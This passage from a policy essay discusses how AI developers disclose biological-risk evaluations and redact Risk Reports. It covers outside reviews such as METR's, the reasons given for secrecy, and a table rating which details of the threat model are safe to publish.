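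These practices don't guarantee that a score has a clear link to a threat. SecureBio promises to disclose how it ran a test and what the model scored, but not which step the test represents or why that step matters. Even a fully independent evaluator could leave that information out.

SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports describes the fuller review that critics of the Mythos 5.1 decision wanted. In such a review, the reviewer sees the non-public evidence and publishes its own conclusions about the risk. Unlike a model tester, the reviewer examines the company's reasoning, including its threat model and the weight it gives each result.

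A review of this kind can produce more than approval or rejection. METR (2026) had access to additional non-public material when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research, a separate threat from weapons. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. An attestation stating only that METR agreed with the conclusion would have left out these problems.

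Under Anthropic's current policy, outside reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential information. But Anthropic only has to commission a review if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic could therefore remove most of the biological threat model from a report without having to commission a review, as long as no model had crossed that unrelated threshold.

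Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves the choice of reviewers, can close this gap by requesting a review of any Risk Report. It has been able to do so since Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026, but had not yet done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* in August.

### Does the hazard explain the secrecy?

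Epoch AI examined developers' biological evaluations in 2025 and found that outsiders could clearly interpret the reported results only for benchmarks, usually because example questions were available. For other kinds of evaluation, readers had too little information to know what the measured performance corresponded to. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

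The risk of helping an attacker cannot explain all of these omissions. For example, Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores in its planning trial, but nobody could use a rubric's maximum score to make a weapon. The same is true of the number of graders, their qualifications, and whether the company set a threshold before or after the test.

Developers acknowledge that they redact information for reasons other than hazard. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic explained that the internal version contained proprietary information and unfinished analysis as well as material that could help attackers. Its current policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as possible reasons for a redaction. Some legal obligations, such as export controls, also concern security, but a company may have purely commercial reasons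 for hiding how it trains or tests a model.

There is still a good case for caution. A company can always publish more later, but it cannot take back a hazardous detail once it is public. Details that seem harmless separately may together describe a route to a weapon, and a safety team preparing for a release may not have time to check every combination. Developers also argue that material kept from the public can still be scrutinized. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much.

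Employees are useful critics, but they have a stake in the company. Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each. If it specified whether it removed material because it was hazardous or because it was commercially confidential, an outside reviewer could check that explanation, and readers would know which omissions might be negotiable.

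### What could be public now

The table groups the parts of the link by how much they would help an attacker. The risk assessments are judgments, because nobody has measured how published threat models affect attackers.

| Part of the link | Risk of publishing it | Level of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, kind of weapon and form of help | Low, because companies' policies already describe them | High |
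| Broad step that a test represents | Low, because lists of the steps are public | STREAM doesn't require it, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft comes close |
| Human baselines | Low | High |
| Redacted sample question | Low if an expert checks the redactions | High in principle, though developers seldom publish one |
| Techniques used to improve the model's performance | Varies with the detail | Disputed |
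| Bottlenecks for known weapons | Low in general terms, higher for specific procedures | Disputed |
| Bottlenecks for novel weapons, and where a particular model helps most | Potentially high | Disputed |

The Frontier Model Forum found no consensus on whether to publish techniques that improve a model's performance. Many experts wanted them public, since a low score means little if the testers barely tried, while others feared that the details would help people misuse the model. The Forum suggests that developers could publish the hours spent or the general approach and keep the rest within trusted networks.

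The dispute over bottlenecks is harder to settle by giving less detail, because for a novel weapon even naming the step may reveal sensitive information. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, still lists what evaluators should share and withhold as an open question. For known weapons, developers could reasonably publish the broad bottleneck, since much of the policy literature already discusses where novices fail. For novel weapons, they could name the actor and the general skill being tested, and have an outside party attest that the skill is scarce and that the test measures it.
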